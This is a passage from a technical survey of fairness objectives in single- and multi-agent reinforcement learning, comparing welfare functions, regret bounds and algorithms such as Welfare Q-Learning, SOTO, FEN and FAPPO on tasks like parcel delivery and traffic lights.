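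### Regret and the scale of the product

Over $T$ episodes, the method gives these bounds, which omit constants and logarithmic factors. The last column divides each party's return by $H$, so every return lies between 0 and 1.

| Objective | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound | Upper bound, returns divided by $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare (product) | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SAT}$ | $nHS\sqrt{AT}$ |
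| Minimum welfare | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Generalized Gini welfare | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ |

With five parties and ten steps, the upper bound for Nash welfare is 50,000 times the bound for minimum welfare or generalized Gini welfare (with weights that add up to 1). A factor of 10,000 comes from scale, because a product of five returns can reach 100,000 while the other two objectives cannot exceed 10. The remaining factor of 5, the number of parties, arises because an error in any party's return affects the product.

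The lower bound shows the same thing. In the hard problem that Mandal and Gan construct, the learner must find the one action, at the end of a branching tree of states, that leads to a good state slightly more than half the time. All the parties have identical rewards, so they never disagree about the best policy. The best attainable product is about $(H/2)^n$, and the lower bound divided by this product is about $n\sqrt{SAT}$. The factor of $n$ comes from multiplying the returns, since if each of ten returns is 1% too low, their product is about 10% too low. The geometric mean would be only 1% too low on this problem, although using it as the objective in bandits can make learning much slower when some party's return is near zero.

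The table therefore does not show that Nash welfare is exponentially harder to learn. A different exponential factor, which does not depend on units, arises if each of the $n$ parties chooses its own action. A central learner then has to consider $A^n$ joint actions, and the $\sqrt A$ in the bound becomes $A^{n/2}$. For ten parties with five actions each, this factor is about 3,100 instead of 2.2. It applies to any welfare function unless the rewards have some helpful structure.

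Mandal and Gan also improve the bound for minimum welfare to $HS\sqrt{AT}$ by relaxing the measure. They sum each party's returns over all $T$ episodes before taking the minimum, so a party that does badly in one episode can catch up in another. This suits parties who are present throughout. The algorithm sets two learners against each other, one choosing policies and the other shifting weight to the parties that have received too little.

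### The cost of planning for generalized Gini welfare

The regret bounds count episodes but not computing time, on which generalized Gini welfare does worst. When the learner knows the environment, planning for this objective takes little computation. The function is the smallest of $n!$ weighted sums, but a solver can sort the parties by return and check only the sum that puts larger weights on poorer parties.

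This shortcut doesn't work for optimistic planning. Mandal and Gan let the learner choose a transition model along with each action, which gives infinitely many variables, so they solve the dual problem, which has finitely many. This takes polynomial time for Nash and minimum welfare. For generalized Gini welfare, the dual has a variable for every ordering of the parties (3.6 million for ten parties), and the time grows as $n^{O(n)}$ for $n$ parties.

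Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2024), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent MDP Using Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the infinite set of variables by using the probabilities of being in a state at a given step, taking an action and arriving in a particular next state. With 20 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, there are 8,000 of these variables. The limits on plausible transition models become linear constraints, so each round of planning is an ordinary convex programme. The paper covers alpha-fairness and max-min fairness but not the Gini family. However, generalized Gini welfare is also concave in the returns, and the sorting shortcut applies to this programme too. The exponential planning time for generalized Gini welfare therefore seems to come from Mandal and Gan's method, not from the objective.

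### Alpha-fairness and the smallest return

For alpha-fairness, the regret bound of Ju and colleagues over $K$ episodes with $N$ parties is

$$C_F\,H^2NS\sqrt{AK},$$

plus terms that do not grow with $K$. The constant $C_F$ is $1/\varepsilon$ for proportional fairness and $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$ for other values of $\alpha$, where $\varepsilon$ is a lower limit on every party's return. To guarantee this limit, they assume that no reward is ever below $\varepsilon/H$.

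The horizon now enters the bound as $H^2$ for any number of parties, even though proportional fairness and the product select the same policy. The bound instead grows as $\varepsilon$, the lower limit on returns, shrinks. If returns can be as low as 0.1, the constant is 10 for proportional fairness and 100 for $\alpha=2$, so a stronger aversion to inequality makes the guarantee weaker. If every reward is at least 0.1, then $\varepsilon=H/10$ and the bound for proportional fairness is $10\,HNS\sqrt{AK}$, which is 10 times the bound for the product with returns divided by $H$.

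Ju and colleagues also study a learner that must work from a fixed set of past data, without experimenting. It plans with pessimistic rewards instead of optimistic ones, and its loss grows with the uncertainty in the data, multiplied by the same $C_F$.

### Estimating the weights from samples

All these planning methods need a separate variable for every state, which is impossible when the state is a camera image. Learners then use policy gradients. For a welfare function $f$ of the expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_n$, the gradient is

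$$\nabla_\theta f(J)=\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla_\theta J_i,$$

so each party's own gradient counts in proportion to how much welfare rises with its return. Under proportional fairness, that weight is $1/J_i$.

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study a bias in this weight. The learner estimates $J_i$ from a batch of episodes, and even if that estimate is right on average, the resulting weight is not. If a party's true return is 1 and the estimates are 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the estimated $1/J_i$ averages 1.33 instead of 1. Larger batches reduce the bias but require more episodes. Earlier guarantees required a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best welfare, so halving the error took sixteen times as many. Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce this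 to $1/\epsilon^2$, the same rate as for a single reward, so halving the error takes four times as many.

The method starts with an estimate from one episode. It then draws a random positive integer $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$, runs $2^q$ episodes, and adds $2^q$ times the difference between the estimate from all of them and the estimate from the first half. On average, the corrected estimate equals that of a very large batch, but the expected number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size. For sufficiently smooth functions, plain batch averages achieve the same rate without the correction. Alpha-fairness is smooth enough if all returns stay above some positive level, which again excludes returns of zero.

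Neither result covers generalized Gini welfare, because both assume that the weights change gradually with the returns. Under Gini welfare, a party's weight depends only on its rank, so it jumps when two parties change places. Small estimation errors don't change the weights when the returns are far apart, but they can swap the weights of two parties whose returns are nearly equal. A learner that succeeds in equalizing the returns will spend much of its time in that situation.

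## Deliveries to two households: fair on average or fair every time

A courier has one parcel a day to deliver, and two households want it. If the courier tosses a coin each morning to choose between them, each household receives half a parcel a day on average, but every day one of them receives nothing. Mandal and Gan use a party's expected return as its utility, and by that measure the households are treated equally.

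If a coin flip decides which household gets each day's delivery, the returns over two days are (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of the returns is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1/2. Alternating between the households always gives (1, 1), with a product of 1. Both policies have expected returns of (1, 1), so a designer who multiplies expected returns cannot tell them apart.

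### Averaging before or after

Let $G$ be the list of returns in a single run. The designer can apply the welfare function $\phi$ to the average of $G$, or average the welfare of each run:

$$\underbrace{\phi(\mathbb E[G])}_{\text{welfare of expected returns}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb E[\phi(G)]}_{\text{expected welfare}}$$

In a survey, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) call the welfare of the expected returns "scalarised expected returns" and the expected welfare "expected scalarised returns". The two are equal when the welfare function $\phi$ is linear, like the utilitarian sum. When $\phi$ is concave, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of the expected returns. This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds because a line between two points on a concave graph never rises above the graph. For example, if returns of (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally likely, the expected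 Gini welfare is 0.5, but the Gini welfare of the expected returns, (1, 1), is 1.

| Policy over two days | Expected returns | Product of expected returns | Expected product | Gini welfare of expected returns | Expected Gini welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 gets both parcels | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One toss settles both days | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A new toss each day | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
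| Alternate | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a coin each day comes closer to matching alternation over longer periods. Over $T$ days, the expected product is $T(T-1)/4$ with daily tosses and $T^2/4$ with alternation (when $T$ is even). The daily coin therefore falls short by a fraction $1/T$, which is half over two days and about 3% over thirty. If a single toss decides every delivery, the expected product is zero for any number of days.

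The exact form of Nash welfare also matters when the objective is expected welfare. Suppose one policy gives both households 1 for certain, and another gives them (0.5, 0.5) or (1.5, 1.5) with equal probability. The second policy has a higher expected product (1.25 against 1), the same expected geometric mean (1), and a lower expected sum of logarithms (−0.29 against 0). The product is not concave, so Jensen's inequality does not apply to it in general, but it does apply when the number of parcels is fixed.

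### What the courier has to remember

Each morning the courier faces the same state, one parcel and two households. A policy that looks only at the state can only give household 1 the parcel with some fixed probability $p$, so the expected product of the two households' totals over two days is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2. To alternate, the courier has to know who got the last parcel. The date is enough to tell if every delivery succeeds, but when chance affects what people receive, the courier needs a record of how much each household has received.

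*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with $n$ users in which one user, chosen at random, first gets a point. The learner then picks one user to leave out, and everybody else gets a point. A learner that remembers the first step leaves out the user who already has a point, so everyone ends with one point and the geometric mean is 1. A learner without memory guesses right one time in $n$, and a wrong guess leaves somebody with nothing, which makes the geometric mean 0. With ten users, its expected geometric mean is at most 0.1.

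The same example gives a different result for the welfare of expected returns. If the memoryless learner leaves out a user at random, each user expects $1/n$ from the first step and $1-1/n$ from the second, so the geometric mean of the expected returns is 1 without any memory. More generally, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some memoryless policy is always optimal for the generalized Gini welfare of expected returns, as long as it may choose at random. For discounted rewards, their proof uses the fact that a memoryless policy can reproduce the occupancy measure of any policy with memory.

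The result of Siddique and colleagues limits a claim in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which states that policies with memory achieve higher welfare of expected returns than those without. Its proposition shows only that the welfare is at least as high, and the two are equal when memoryless policies can randomise. Memory does help a learner that never randomises. Without memory, such a courier always makes the same choice and gives everything to one household, but with memory the courier can alternate and share the parcels evenly.

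### Why step-by-step updates fail

Ordinary value learning sets the value of today to today's reward plus the value of tomorrow. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026) notes that a non-linear welfare function contradicts this decomposition. When the courier alternates between households, the first day gives (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1). The product is 0 on each day, so the update adds them to get 0, but the two-day total is (1, 1), which has a product of 1.

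For expected welfare there is a repair. The learner adds the returns accrued so far, $R$, to the state, and receives at each step the resulting increase in welfare,

$$\tilde r=\phi(R+r)-\phi(R).$$

These increases add up to the final welfare minus $\phi(0)$, so any standard algorithm can maximise them. Under Gini welfare, the first parcel adds 0.25. The second adds 0.75 if it goes to the other household and 0.25 if it goes to the same one.

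Tracking how many parcels each household has received makes the set of states much larger. Five households can share 100 parcels in about 4.6 million ways, and the learner may need a different choice for each. Fan and colleagues prove that no fast method can solve the problem in general unless P = NP. Their problem includes handing out indivisible goods one at a time, where even getting within a certain constant factor of the best Nash welfare is NP-hard.

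The repair does not work for the welfare of expected returns, which also depends on what the parties would receive in other runs. Siddique and colleagues point out that a learner that replans halfway may also have reason to abandon a policy that was optimal at the start. But the welfare of expected returns is much easier to compute when the probabilities are known, because tossing a coin for the parcel gives each household half of it in expectation, and the problem becomes the concave programme over occupancy measures described earlier.

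### The case for each objective

Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) argue for expected welfare in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*. They study a fleet of agents that delivers a limited stock of resources to several types of household, and they want each type to receive the same proportion in every run. One of their examples has two steps and two constants, here set to 10 and 2. The first step always gives (0, 10). In the second, a safe action adds (10, 0), for a total of (10, 10), while a risky action adds (0, 10) or (20, −8) with equal probability, for a total of (0, 20) or (20, 2).

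The risky action has expected returns of (10, 11), whose product is 110, compared with 100 for the safe one, but its expected product is only 20. Chouaki and colleagues consider the safe action fairer because the risky one never produces an even division. They acknowledge, however, that a learner that maximises expected Nash welfare can choose a policy that is Pareto-dominated in expected returns. Here, the risky action gives the second type more on average and the first type no less. To address this, they compare whole distributions of returns instead of averages.

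*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues instead that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is non-linear, and that only the welfare of expected returns can. Non-linearity explains why the two objectives differ but gives no reason to prefer either one. A one-day run gives a better argument for the same conclusion. An impartial welfare function scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same, so expected welfare is the same whether the courier tosses a coin or always picks household 1. Maximising expected welfare each day would therefore allow the courier to deliver 365 parcels to household 1 and none to household 2 over a year, whereas maximising the welfare of expected returns would not.

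Chouaki and colleagues are therefore right that equal averages do little for a household that lives through only one run, and the alignment paper is right that expected welfare can ignore who is favoured from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues recommend expected welfare when the result of a single run matters most, and the welfare of expected returns when a policy runs many times and its rewards accumulate. Many deliveries fall between these two cases, because households stay for months. For them, it seems best to make the run as long as the period over which a household's parcels add up, and then use expected welfare. If the run is a year, a courier who always picks household 1 scores (365, 0), and one who tosses a coin once a year to choose that year's household does no better.

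The alignment paper aims to maximise the welfare of expected returns, but it trains on the increases $\tilde r$ described above, which add up to expected welfare. The paper treats the two objectives as equivalent, but they can differ when returns vary between runs. In its own example, two users have accrued (10, 2) or (2, 10), and the last action gives one of them a point. If both histories are equally likely, helping the poorer user and tossing a coin both lead to expected returns of (6.5, 6.5), so the welfare of expected returns is the same. Expected Gini welfare is higher for helping the poorer user, at 4.75 compared with 4.5 for the coin toss.

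### Deep learning with generalized Gini welfare

Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep learning algorithms to maximise the generalized Gini welfare of expected returns. The first, the deep Q-network (DQN), predicts the return that follows each action. Their version predicts a separate return for each user, and its updates assume that the next action will be the one with the highest welfare. They point out that this maximises expected welfare, which is only a lower bound on the intended objective. The other two, A2C and PPO, are policy-gradient methods. Their adapted versions weight each user's gradient according to that user's rank, optimise the intended objective directly, and allow random policies.

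They also treat systems that run indefinitely, for which the natural measure is average reward per step. If the learner can keep moving between all the states that matter, the best fair policy doesn't depend on the starting state. Training with a discount factor $\gamma$ lowers average welfare somewhat, but the loss shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In their traffic simulation, PPO scored about the same with $\gamma=0.99$ as with $\gamma=0.99999$.

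They tested the algorithms with weights that halve at each rank, in three simulations:

- Protecting two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, over ten years. The learner can introduce otters, control their numbers, fight poaching, mix the last two or do nothing.
- Traffic lights at one intersection, with the four directions of traffic as users.
- Bandwidth in a data centre with 16 host computers.

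With the two species, the standard algorithms reached higher total densities, while the Gini versions kept the two densities closer together and made the lower one higher. The adapted DQN did well there but was weaker at the intersection, where the adapted PPO had the highest welfare. Siddique and colleagues suggest that the intersection calls for random policies, which DQN does not learn. They computed welfare from returns averaged over the test runs, so the scores do not show how uneven the returns were within single runs.

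*FairDICE* (2025) covers learners that have only stored data and cannot experiment. It maximises the alpha-fairness of expected returns while keeping the policy close to the behaviour in the data. It also finds the weights on the parties that a plain weighted sum would need to produce the same policy.

### Q-learning with Nash welfare

Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-Learning aims at the expected geometric mean. At each step, the learner:

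1. adds its prediction of each user's future return, for every action, to what that user has already received in the episode;
2. takes the action whose total has the highest geometric mean, or occasionally a random action;
3. moves its prediction for that action towards the reward it received plus the prediction for the best next action, which it picks by looking at future returns alone.

On the courier's second day, the predicted deliveries to the two households are (1, 0) if the courier goes to household 1 and (0, 1) if it goes to household 2. Both pairs have a geometric mean of 0, so the predictions alone do not settle the choice. If household 1 got the first parcel, adding past deliveries gives (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their geometric means are 0 and 1, so the courier goes to household 2.

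The algorithm compensates for past bad luck but doesn't account for variation in future outcomes, because it predicts only their averages. For example, an action that leads to (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability has an average of (1, 1), so the learner prefers it to a certain (0.9, 0.9), even though (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a geometric mean of zero.

Fan and colleagues also give a proof that the predictions converge, but one step fails when two actions nearly tie. If the predictions for the next state are (4, 1) and (1, 4), a tiny change in either can switch the learner from one to the other. The value it copies then changes by 3, but the proof requires it to change by less than the predictions did.

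The algorithm still did well in their experiments, with results averaged over 50 runs. In the first, a taxi earned a separate reward for each route. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest geometric mean and the second-highest total. The best fixed weighted sum had the highest total but the lowest geometric mean, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Changing routes every 227 steps came close to Welfare Q-Learning, but finding the right interval took a separate search. This strategy did worse in the second environment, where gold, gems and swords appear and vanish at random, because the agent walked past nearby items of the wrong type. When the researchers raised the reward for swords to 50, the agent with a weighted sum switched to collecting swords and neglected gems, while the Nash agent kept collecting roughly the same mixture.

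Other methods take future luck into account. Chouaki and colleagues extend a policy gradient method to several agents that each learn their own policy. The method multiplies each update by the welfare of the whole run, past and future, and gives the policy the accrued returns as an input. They report that their version matched the fairness of a central controller on the delivery task. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, by Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, combines Q-learning with ideas from distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the spread of returns as well as their average. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) presents an algorithm with a proven approximation guarantee for expected welfare.

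### Fairness before the end of the run

Expected welfare measures each run as a whole, but households also care about what happens along the way. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to send 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In the first, country A receives 20,000 doses a month for the first two months, and country B receives 20,000 a month for the last two. In the second, each country receives 10,000 every month. The totals are the same, but under the first plan country B waits two months for its first dose.

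Their remedy is to score the division at several points in time and combine the scores. In one of their experiments, the score at each step is $\sum_i\log(U_i+1)$, where $U_i$ is the amount party $i$ has received so far. If we score the vaccine deliveries this way every month, in units of 10,000 doses, the scores add up to 8.6 for the first plan and 9.6 for the second.

Such scores require the learner to remember past allocations. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track a measure of each party's standing only if the measure takes finitely many values and a finite automaton can recognise the histories that produce each value. Running totals fail this test in an endless process, but they cause no trouble in a run of fixed length. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) keeps the memory bounded by giving older allocations less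 weight. If the weight of each past parcel falls by 10% a day, the total for a household that receives a parcel every day never exceeds 10. But the courier's neglect of a household two months ago then has almost no effect on that household's total.

Large memories also slow learning, since the learner rarely sees the same situation with the same totals twice. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, uses each experience many times. In their test, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and the server gives it to one of five customers, some of whom may be absent. The number of doughnuts each customer has eaten does not affect who is at the counter, so after each step the learner can work out what would have happened with different totals and learn from those invented cases as well. FairQCM accumulated more Nash welfare than a learner with the same memory but no invented cases,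 and more than a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember.

### Steering a policy after training

The alignment paper's method starts from a policy already trained to maximise total reward and leaves it unchanged. A second network learns from recorded runs how much each action adds to generalized Gini welfare, given the state and the returns so far. When the policy acts, the method raises the probability of actions with high welfare scores. The table shows its results in a simulated field with four crops, where each crop counts as a party.

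| Agent | Total reward | Least-collected crop | Most-collected crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| PPO, steered afterwards | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO, trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| A2C, trained on the total | 600 | 0.01 | 600 |
| A2C, steered afterwards | 695 | 0.02 | 625 |
| A2C, trained on Gini welfare | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |

Steering raised the total, which suggests that the original policies were far from optimal even at their own task. But it did little for balance, and the steered PPO agent still got 90% of its reward from one crop. With weights that halve at each rank, its Gini welfare is at most about 64, compared with at least 78 for the PPO agent that trained on Gini welfare from the start. A2C gained nothing from training on Gini welfare, however, so choosing a fair objective does not guarantee that an algorithm can reach it.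 Steering worked much better with the otters and abalone, where the steered agents had the most even densities of all.

### Preferences unknown in advance

A designer may not know how averse to inequality the users are. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* trains one network that takes the weights of generalized Gini welfare as an input, so a user can choose them after training. It compares a basic version, a version that also tracks accrued rewards, and a version that tracks them and acts at random. On a small grid with gold, gems and stones, it compares the policies by hypervolume, which measures the range of returns that a set of policies covers.

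The basic version scored 16.9, and a standard method that uses plain weighted sums scored 17.5. Memory raised the basic version's score to 20.4, and random actions raised it to 24.4. In an advertising task with seven products, all four scored between 10.4 and 10.6, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

The paper's test with unfamiliar preferences is less informative than it looks. It used the weights (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) for the two species. Since the larger weight always goes to the poorer party, the first and third settings are equivalent, and the second is the plain average.

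*Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids choosing weights during training. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if it gives at least as much to the poorest party, to the poorest two combined, and so on up to the whole group, and gives more in at least one of these totals. For example, (2, 3) dominates (3, 1), because the poorest party gets 2 instead of 1 and the group gets 5 instead of 4. A dominated policy has lower generalized Gini welfare under every valid set of weights, so the learner can discard it before anyone has chosen the weights.

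## Traffic lights, data centres and a collecting game

The courier was one learner serving several households. With more parties, a single learner soon has too much to decide. For nine road junctions with four light phases each, a central controller would have to observe every queue and choose among 262,144 combinations at every decision. Zimmer and colleagues instead put a separate agent at each junction. Each agent observes only its own surroundings and sets only its own lights, but all nine train on the same welfare function.

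Their model distinguishes the agents from the users whose utilities count, such as the drivers at a junction, and assigns each user to one agent. In most of their tests, each agent has exactly one user, so the agent's return can stand in for the user's.

### The gradient for one agent

As with a single learner, each party's own gradient counts in proportion to the slope of welfare in that party's return. For agent $i$, whose policy has the parameters $\theta_i$, the gradient of agent $k$'s return $J_k$ averages agent $k$'s advantage $A_k$, which measures how much better things turned out for $k$ than expected, times the direction that makes agent $i$'s action $a_i$ more probable given its observation $o_i$. The other agents' policies drop out, because the agents choose independently and only one factor in the joint probability depends on $\theta_i$. Moving the slopes inside the average gives

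$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\phi(J)=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial J_k}A_k\Big)\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\Big].$$

The agent learns as it would for itself, but uses a weighted sum of all agents' advantages in place of its own. Under generalized Gini welfare, the weight on agent $k$ is set by its rank. Under alpha-fairness the weight is $J_k^{-\alpha}$, and under the sum of logarithms it is $1/J_k$. The product and the geometric mean use the weights $1/J_k$ multiplied by a common factor, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

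Suppose three agents have returns of 2, 5 and 10. Agent 3, the richest, stands next to a ghost and leaves it for agent 1, which may or may not reach it. The advantages are −1 for agent 3, 0.6 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2. If the weighted sum of these advantages is positive, agent 3 becomes more likely to leave the ghost next time. The table shows the result for these returns and for a more equal group with returns of 9, 10 and 11.

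| Objective | Weights at (2, 5, 10) | Weighted sum | Weights at (9, 10, 11) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3's own return | 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | −1 |
| Utilitarian sum | 1, 1, 1 | −0.4 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.4 |
| Generalized Gini, weights $1/2^i$ | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Nash welfare (sum of logarithms) | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.111, 0.1, 0.091 | −0.024 |
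| Alpha-fairness, α = 0.9 | 0.536, 0.235, 0.126 | 0.196 | 0.138, 0.126, 0.116 | −0.032 |

Under generalized Gini welfare, agent 3 learns to give way whether it leads agent 1 by 8 points or by 2, because only their ranks matter. Under Nash welfare, it gives way only when the gap is large and otherwise keeps the ghost.

### What an agent cannot measure

To use the formula, agent 3 needs an estimate of how its choice changed agent 1's expected future reward. A central critic, a network that takes in all observations and actions, could provide this, but Zimmer and colleagues do without one so that the method can scale. Instead, each agent calculates an advantage from its own reward and predictions and sends it to the others, which put it into the weighted sum.

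The paper's appendix shows how this shortcut can fail. If agent 1's advantage depended only on what agent 1 saw and did, it would on average be unrelated to agent 3's choice, and its term in agent 3's gradient would average out to zero. Agent 3 would then learn only from its own advantage times a positive weight, which is selfish learning at a different speed. In practice the messages carry some of the missing information, because agent 1 calculates its advantage from rewards it actually received, which agent 3 may have affected, though eight other agents may have affected them too.

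The convergence theorem therefore guarantees only that welfare comes within a certain distance of the optimum, and the distance grows with this error. Zimmer and colleagues concede that one cannot reasonably neglect the error when the agents depend on each other, which is the case of most interest. The theorem also assumes that returns are concave in the policies' parameters, which *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* criticises as idealised. If returns are concave only near the starting point, the theorem covers only a local optimum.

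### A selfish half and a team half

The messages can also mislead an agent about its own skill. If it collects a ghost just as three others have bad luck, the weighted sum may be negative, and the agent unlearns something useful. To address this, Zimmer and colleagues split each agent into two networks, a method they call SOTO, for self-oriented and team-oriented. The self-oriented network learns only from the agent's own advantage, and the team-oriented network learns from the weighted sum. Besides the usual observations, the team-oriented network receives the neighbours' estimated returns and the action probabilities that the self-oriented network proposes. An agent poorer than its neighbours can copy the proposal, while a richer one can learn to depart from it.

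During training an agent acts with one network at a time and updates only that one. In episode $e$ of $E$, it picks the self-oriented network with probability

$$\beta=\max\Big(1-\frac{e}{0.5E},\,0\Big),$$

and it draws again after every batch of 25 to 128 steps, depending on the task. It starts out entirely selfish, acts for the team half the time after a quarter of the training, and from the midpoint on uses only the team-oriented network.

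Each agent sends its estimated return to its neighbours both during and after training, because agents need these estimates to determine whether they are ahead or behind. During training, it also sends its advantages, either to every other agent or, in a fully decentralised version, only to its neighbours. In a group of ten, an agent with three neighbours sends about 12 numbers per step during training in the first case and 6 in the second.

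### FEN, which targets the coefficient of variation

Jiang and Lu's method from 2019, the fair-efficient network or FEN, uses no welfare function. Jiang and Lu wanted a low coefficient of variation, but a single agent cannot control that because it depends on everybody's returns. They gave each agent a substitute reward instead:

$$\hat r_i=\frac{\bar u/c}{\epsilon+|u_i/\bar u-1|}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the agent's average reward per step so far, $\bar u$ is the group's average, $c$ is the largest reward anyone can get in one step, and $\epsilon=0.1$. The numerator grows with the group's average reward, and the denominator penalises an agent for being far above or below that average.

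If four agents each average 0.2 and $c$ is 1, each gets a substitute reward of 2. If one of them then raises its average to 0.22 without lowering the others' averages, its substitute reward drops to 1.18. It therefore has reason to refuse the gain, even though efficiency requires taking it. Jiang and Lu assume that self-interested agents would already use up a scarce resource, so that one agent has almost no effect on the average. Where that holds, such gains are rare.

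Each FEN agent also has a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy maximises the agent's own reward, and the other three are rewarded for behaving in ways that are easy to tell apart. After training, the controller tended to choose the selfish sub-policy when the agent was below average and one of the others when it was above. The agents estimate the average by gossip, repeatedly adjusting their estimates towards their neighbours'. In Zimmer and colleagues' configuration, this took about 30 messages per step.

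### Three tests

Zimmer and colleagues tested SOTO with generalized Gini welfare, using weights of $1/2^i$, and with alpha-fairness at $\alpha=0.9$. Their first test was the pac-man game, which Jiang and Lu call the Matthew effect after the saying that the rich get richer. SOTO with Gini welfare had a higher total score than FEN and spread it more evenly. SOTO with alpha-fairness gave the poorest agent more than FEN did but had a higher coefficient of variation. The totals are not comparable with Jiang and Lu's 830 ghosts, because better training settings made even purely selfish agents almost twice as productive.

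Several variants show that the two networks mattered in this game. A single network optimising the same welfare functions did worse on every measure. A SOTO agent whose self-oriented half kept its random starting weights also did worse. A single network trained first on its own advantage and later on the weighted sum did well until the second phase, when it lost much of what it had learned.

Another variant let only the first two agents collect one of the three ghosts, so an even split left the group with less than it could have collected. FEN's two privileged agents collected no more than the others, whereas SOTO with alpha-fairness collected many of the restricted ghosts. Zimmer and colleagues sensibly discount the coefficient of variation here because the agents differ in what they can do.

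In the second test, nine agents controlled the traffic lights in a simulated three-by-three grid of junctions for 5,000 seconds, with a decision every ten seconds. Agents that each minimised the waiting at their own junction did better than random switching but worse than a fixed cycle with a well-chosen period. SOTO with Gini welfare had the shortest waiting times. Helping neighbouring junctions evidently benefited everyone, so equity did not reduce efficiency in this test.

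On the traffic lights, FEN had a lower coefficient of variation than random switching but the longest total waiting time of any method. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to a vicious circle they saw in several tasks. When several agents pick a bad sub-policy at once, the average falls, and the agents still doing well lower their own performance to close the gap. The formula may also contribute. If the average is negative and $c$ is positive, a larger deviation moves the fraction closer to zero, which raises the substitute reward.

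In the data centre, 16 host computers share a network of 20 switches, and each host's agent sets its own bandwidth $a_i$. The reward is $a_i(1-2q)$, where $q$ is the longest queue in the network, so sending more lowers the reward once $q$ exceeds one half. SOTO with Gini welfare had a high total bandwidth and a lower coefficient of variation than FEN. A fixed rule that gave every host the same bandwidth necessarily had the lowest coefficient, but a lower total.

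Zimmer and colleagues did not run alpha-fairness on the traffic lights or the data centre because the rewards there can be negative, and $J^{-0.9}$ has no real value for a negative return. Generalized Gini welfare still works because its weights depend only on the order of the returns. Adding a constant to make the returns positive would also change the objective, as on the machine. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* includes such a constant in its objective. The paper's safety guarantee weakens as the constant shrinks, because the slopes get steeper and the agents must take smaller steps.

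### Later versions of the method

*Towards Fair and Efficient Policy Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) drops the two-part network. In its algorithm, FAPPO, each agent has a single network and learns independently, using the rank weights of generalized Gini welfare. A variant, AT-FAPPO, lets the agents exchange information through an attention mechanism that learns which agents' messages to attend to. Both algorithms had higher totals and lower coefficients of variation than SOTO and FEN in the pac-man game and in a small grid world with three agents and random movements.

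This seems to conflict with Zimmer and colleagues' finding that one network is not enough. One possible reason is that FAPPO calculates each agent's advantage from the team's reward rather than its own. Each agent's training signal then directly reflects how its actions affect the others, information that SOTO's local critics lack. Siddique, Li and Cao did not test this change separately. A related workshop paper, *Fairness in Traffic Control* (2024), finds that training on expected rewards often leads to unequal treatment of junctions, and then adapts three standard algorithms to generalized Gini welfare.

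*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* has the strongest theoretical guarantees. Its agents divide every advantage by the corresponding return raised to the power $\alpha$, as in the gradient above, but they update one at a time, in random order. Each agent accounts for the changes earlier agents have made and limits the size of its own. The paper proves that welfare never falls from one round to the next and that the policies approach an equilibrium, where no agent can raise welfare by changing only its own policy.

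### Four agents and one server

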